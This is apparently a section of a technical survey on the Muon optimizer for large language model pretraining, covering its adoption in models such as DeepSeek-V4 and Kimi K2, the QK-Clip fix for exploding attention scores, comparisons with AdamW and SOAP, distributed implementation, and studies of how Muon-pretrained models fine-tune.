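DeepSeek's largest Muon model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026). In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers cite faster convergence and better stability as reasons for using Muon. They scaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's so that they could reuse their AdamW settings, as did Moonshot and Zhipu.

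Later models use Muon with modifications. A transformer usually stores the query weights of all its attention heads in one matrix, and ordinary Muon orthogonalizes them together. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that orthogonalizing each head separately gave better results, and that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 found the same. Kimi K3 is the largest of these models, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model trained mainly with Muon.

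*On MUON optimization* (2026) points out that Muon and its variants are overrepresented among the highest-scoring language models whose optimizer is public. This comparison excludes models whose developers have not disclosed the optimizer.

The adoption of Muon is weak evidence of how much compute it saves. Moonshot justified using Muon for Kimi K2 with the earlier Moonlight experiments, in which AdamW's learning rate was probably too low. Kimi K2 also differs from earlier models in its data and architecture, so its test scores can't be attributed to the optimizer. These runs do show that Muon can train a model stably on tens of trillions of tokens, and that several teams with the means to test alternatives thought it worth the engineering effort.

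### Exploding attention scores and MuonClip

Muon's main problem at large scale was in attention. Each attention head computes a query $q_i = W_q x_i$ and a key $k_j = W_k x_j$ for the tokens it compares, where $x$ is the layer's input. The score is $q_i \cdot k_j$ divided by the square root of the head's size. Softmax then gives each token a weight proportional to the exponential of its score, so a token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. When scores reach 1,000, a head may attend to a single token, and a rounding error of 0.1% shifts a score by 1, which changes the relative weight by a factor of 2.7.

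Moonshot's researchers saw this growth more often with Muon than with AdamW. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. Scores that large usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence.

The growth has to come from the weights, because

$$|q_i\cdot k_j| \le \|W_q\|_2\,\|W_k\|_2\,\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|,$$

and normalization keeps the inputs $x$ from growing. Moonshot's hypothesis is that Muon enlarges the spectral norms of $W_q$ and $W_k$ because its updates are equally strong in every direction. An update raises a singular value of the weights when one of its own directions lines up with the corresponding direction in the weights. AdamW's updates have only a few strong directions and so fewer chances to line up. In the 16-billion-parameter Moonlight model, the singular values of the weights were indeed more evenly spread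 with Muon than with AdamW. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that alignment causes the growth.

MuonClip adds a correction called QK-Clip to Muon. After each update, it checks the largest score $S_h$ that each head produced in the current batch. If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the optimizer shrinks that head's weights:

$$\gamma_h = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{S_h}\right), \qquad W_q^h \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W_q^h, \qquad W_k^h \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W_k^h.$$

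With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, $\gamma_h$ is 0.25. Both matrices shrink by half, and since the score is a product of the two, the same inputs would now give a score of 100. In Kimi K2's form of attention, the heads share part of the key. The optimizer leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full $\gamma_h$.

Capping the attention scores would not solve the problem, because the queries and keys could still grow. Normalizing queries and keys is a common alternative, but it doesn't work for Kimi K2, which never computes its full keys when generating text. DeepSeek-V4's attention allows normalization, so its developers left out QK-Clip.

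For Kimi K2, Moonshot set the threshold to 100. The largest scores rose to that limit, stayed there and began to fall after about 30% of training. QK-Clip acted at least once on 12.7% of the heads during the first 70,000 steps and never again after that. The loss never spiked. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and a much stricter threshold of 30, clipping had a negligible effect on the loss, so it seems safe as well as effective. Motif 3's developers check the scores only every ten steps and use the same threshold of 100 in the main stage of training.

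### NVIDIA's comparison with AdamW

Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the largest direct comparison. They trained a standard transformer with 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. The longest of these runs used about $5\times10^{22}$ operations, roughly a sixtieth of Kimi K2's compute.

With 25 million tokens per batch, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW and had fewer loss spikes. The researchers plot the difference in loss but don't convert it into a compute multiplier. The table gives test scores in percent and batch sizes in tokens. The 30-billion-parameter model was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the 72-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion.

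| Tests | 30B, AdamW, 25M | 30B, Muon, 25M | 30B, Muon, 50M | 30B, Muon, 75M | 72B, AdamW, 25M | 72B, Muon, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Math average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

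At the same batch size, Muon matched or beat AdamW in every row. It kept most of that lead with batches three times as large, a result more useful to a developer who wants to use more chips. The scores for the 72-billion-parameter model are mixed, with Muon 4.5 points ahead in coding and 3.2 behind in math. Some of these gaps could be due to chance. HumanEval, which contributes much of the coding lead, has only 164 problems.

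The two runs compared at 72 billion parameters also differed in more than the optimizer. The Muon run used twice the batch size of the AdamW run. It ramped up the batch size in stages, starting at 2 million tokens and doubling each time, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The AdamW run had no ramp-up. Khona and colleagues tried the same ramp-up and a batch of 50 million tokens with AdamW in a 1-trillion-token run of the 30-billion-parameter model, but the changes didn't help AdamW as they had helped Muon.

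AdamW might have done better at a batch size of 50 million tokens with more tuning. Khona and colleagues matched the typical size of the updates so that all the optimizers could share one learning rate, and they left tuning AdamW's $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ at larger batch sizes to future work. They kept weight decay at 0.1 throughout, although the results in *Power Lines* suggest that it should rise with batch size. Muon used the same weight decay, and its learning rate wasn't tuned either, so it is hard to say which optimizer was hurt more by the lack of tuning. The study provides evidence that Muon performs better in large runs and tolerates large batches better, but it doesn't show whether AdamW has to degrade at 50 million tokens.

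For most of the weights, these batch sizes are also less extreme than they look. In the 30-billion-parameter model, each token goes to 6 of 128 experts, so with 50 million tokens per batch, the average expert receives only 2.3 million. Only the shared layers, such as attention, process the full batch.

The public version of SOAP diverged on the 8-billion-parameter model. The same researchers stabilized it by refreshing its eigenvectors at every step and including the newest gradient in each refresh. Refreshing them at every step without that gradient wasn't enough to stabilize it.

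Switching to KL-SOAP then reduced the remaining spikes. Ordinary SOAP averages $GG^\top$, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the gradient's singular values. KL-SOAP divides by the eigenvalues of the matrix for the other side, so if both matrices settle at the same eigenvalues $\Lambda$,

$$\Lambda = \Sigma^2\Lambda^{-1}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Lambda = \Sigma.$$

For a gradient with singular values 10 and 0.1, the eigenvalues then differ by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000, which makes rounding errors less harmful.

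With this repair, SOAP had a slightly lower loss than Muon for most of training in another 30-billion-parameter model, at batch sizes from 25 to 100 million tokens. Khona and colleagues recommend KL-SOAP over Muon when memory is not a constraint. SOAP stores about six times as many numbers as Muon for a square matrix.

### Splitting matrix updates across chips

Large training runs divide the optimizer's work among many chips. This is easy with AdamW because it updates each weight separately. A common method flattens all the weights into one long list, cuts it into equal pieces and gives each chip one piece, along with its momentum and second moments. Muon needs the whole gradient matrix to orthogonalize it, and dividing the list equally would usually split matrices between chips. The chips would then have to exchange the missing parts at every step.

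Khona and colleagues avoid splitting matrices by keeping each one on a single chip. They sort the matrices by size and assign them to chips in turn, so that each chip gets a similar load. Each chip updates its matrices and sends the results to the others while the next forward pass is running. The first layers can start as soon as their new weights arrive, which hides much of the communication time.

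Some layers are so large that developers split a single matrix over several chips even for the forward pass. Khona and colleagues describe three ways to handle this. Each chip can orthogonalize only its own part, which adds little overhead but changes the update. Each chip can instead collect the full matrix and repeat the same calculation, which suits small layers. Or the chips can divide the calculation and combine intermediate results at every Newton-Schulz iteration, which suits large layers.

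DeepSeek uses a packing algorithm to distribute the matrices outside the experts across chips, with at most five per chip. Padding the loads to equal size typically takes less than 10% more memory. If there are more chips than this scheme can use, groups of chips compute the same updates. The experts are easier to distribute because there are many of them. DeepSeek also rounds the experts' gradients to 16 bits before sending them, which halves the communication, but adds them up in 32 bits.

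Neither NVIDIA's study nor DeepSeek's account of its implementation gives the share of step time that the optimizer still takes. The optimizer's arithmetic alone should be a small share. In Kimi K2, each token goes to 8 of 384 routed experts, so the average expert gets 1.4 million of the 67 million tokens in a batch. The shorter side of an expert's matrices is 2,048, so by the earlier formula, five Newton-Schulz iterations add at most $5\times2{,}048/1.4\text{ million} = 0.7\%$ to the computation for these matrices. Redundant calculation, communication and uneven loads add further overhead.

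Clipping adds little more time per step. In *Musec* (2026), a study of small models, MuonClip was consistently the slowest method tested, but the methods' step times differed by at most 6% at each of three model sizes.

The number of iterations also affects how much compute Muon uses. DeepSeek-V4 runs ten iterations, the first eight with Muon's standard coefficients and the last two with coefficients that make the singular values settle at 1. Five standard iterations raise a singular value of 0.0001 only to about 0.05, while DeepSeek-V4's ten raise it to 1.00.

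Magakyan and colleagues studied whether large models need this precision. They trained models with 77 to 354 million parameters while orthogonalizing only the strongest directions. Keeping the top half had little effect, but keeping a quarter made training 10% to 20% less token-efficient, and keeping a tenth made it about 50% less so. They also found, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, that the singular values of the normalized momentum shrink as models grow, roughly as $N^{-0.25}$ in most layers but as fast as $N^{-0.96}$ in some late layers. These exponents imply that in a model 100 times as large, the values would be about 3 times smaller in most layers and up to 83 times smaller in some late ones. Five iterations should therefore remain enough for most layers, while some late layers would need more iterations or better coefficients. DeepSeek applies ten iterations to every layer,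 which probably wastes some computation.

### Whether the advantage survives fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on smaller datasets, for instance to make it follow instructions, and this can erase some of what it learned in pretraining. A lower pretraining loss is therefore less useful if fine-tuning damages the model more.

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, tested this with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Their models had 30 to 600 million parameters and trained on 150 million to 154 billion tokens of web text. They fine-tuned each model at many learning rates on four datasets covering math, instructions and music. After each fine-tuning run, they measured loss on the new task and on the original text, using the second to measure forgetting. They then compared the best trade-offs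 between these losses that each pretrained model could reach.

Muon always had lower pretraining loss than AdamW when both were tuned to minimize that loss. After fine-tuning, Muon's models did better than AdamW's if they had seen little pretraining data, but worse if they had seen a lot. On one of the math datasets, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and at 10 in the largest. The total token counts at those points were similar, at 9.6 billion and 6 billion. The reversal also appeared when the researchers chose pretraining settings for the best result after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss.

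Two results may explain why the ranking of Muon and AdamW reverses at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. At 40 tokens per parameter, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrank as models grew, and Muon's models forgot more than AdamW's for the same amount of learning.

To explain the forgetting, Li, Gai and colleagues define a margin-to-spread ratio. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the ratio is

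$$\rho = \frac{\text{score of the correct token} - \text{mean score of the wrong tokens}}{\text{standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores}}.$$

If fine-tuning disturbs the scores at random, a correct answer with a high ratio is more likely to keep the highest score. In their language models, Muon had the higher ratio with little pretraining data and AdamW had the higher ratio with a lot, which matches the results after fine-tuning. They also proved, for a single weight matrix that stores random facts, that after one training step gradient descent's ratio divided by Muon's rises with the number of facts, towards $3\pi/8 \approx 1.18$. The proof doesn't cover AdamW or later steps, but their simulations of longer training show the same trend.

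Ruan, Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier study, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026). They pretrained language models with 124 and 354 million parameters on at least 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned all the weights. Models pretrained with Muon did better on the new tasks than those pretrained with Adam and handled corrupted text better. Their hidden vectors also spread information over more directions, which could make the models easier to adapt.

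The conflict more likely comes from how the studies judged transfer than from too little pretraining data. At 40 tokens per parameter, the larger of these models was trained on 14 billion tokens, more than AdamW needed to overtake Muon on the math dataset. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues judged transfer by performance on the new task, while Li, Gai and colleagues also counted forgetting, and a model can learn a new task better yet lose more of its old knowledge. The point of reversal also varied between fine-tuning datasets, so the choice of tasks may matter too.

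The study by Li, Gai and colleagues is more worrying for developers than the other because it is larger and tests a wide range of data. Kimi K2 trained on 15 tokens per parameter, or 475 per active parameter, and on over a thousand times as many tokens as AdamW needed to overtake Muon in the small models. If the trend continued, AdamW would have been the better choice for every large model described here. But that is a large extrapolation, from 600 million parameters to a trillion and from fine-tuning on one small dataset at a time to the long and varied fine-tuning of commercial models. Moonshot recommends fine-tuning Kimi K2 with Muon because its earlier experiments found that this works best for models pretrained with Muon. Li, Gai and colleagues fine-tuned such models with both optimizers and found neither consistently better, so a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers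 doesn't explain their result.

### Muon's saving and overall algorithmic progress

Even the highest estimate of Muon's saving is modest next to the overall pace of improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a saving of 1.4 times equals about two months of progress, and a saving of 2 times equals between four and five months. A developer gets this gain only once, when switching from AdamW. Other single changes bring similar savings. In Moonshot's experiments for Kimi K2, raising the ratio of total experts to experts used per token from 8 to 48 reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.69. A year later, *Kimi K3* (2026) reported an improvement of about 2.5 times in overall scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, from changes to the architecture, data and training methods.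 Kimi K2 already used Muon, so the switch from AdamW contributed nothing to that figure.
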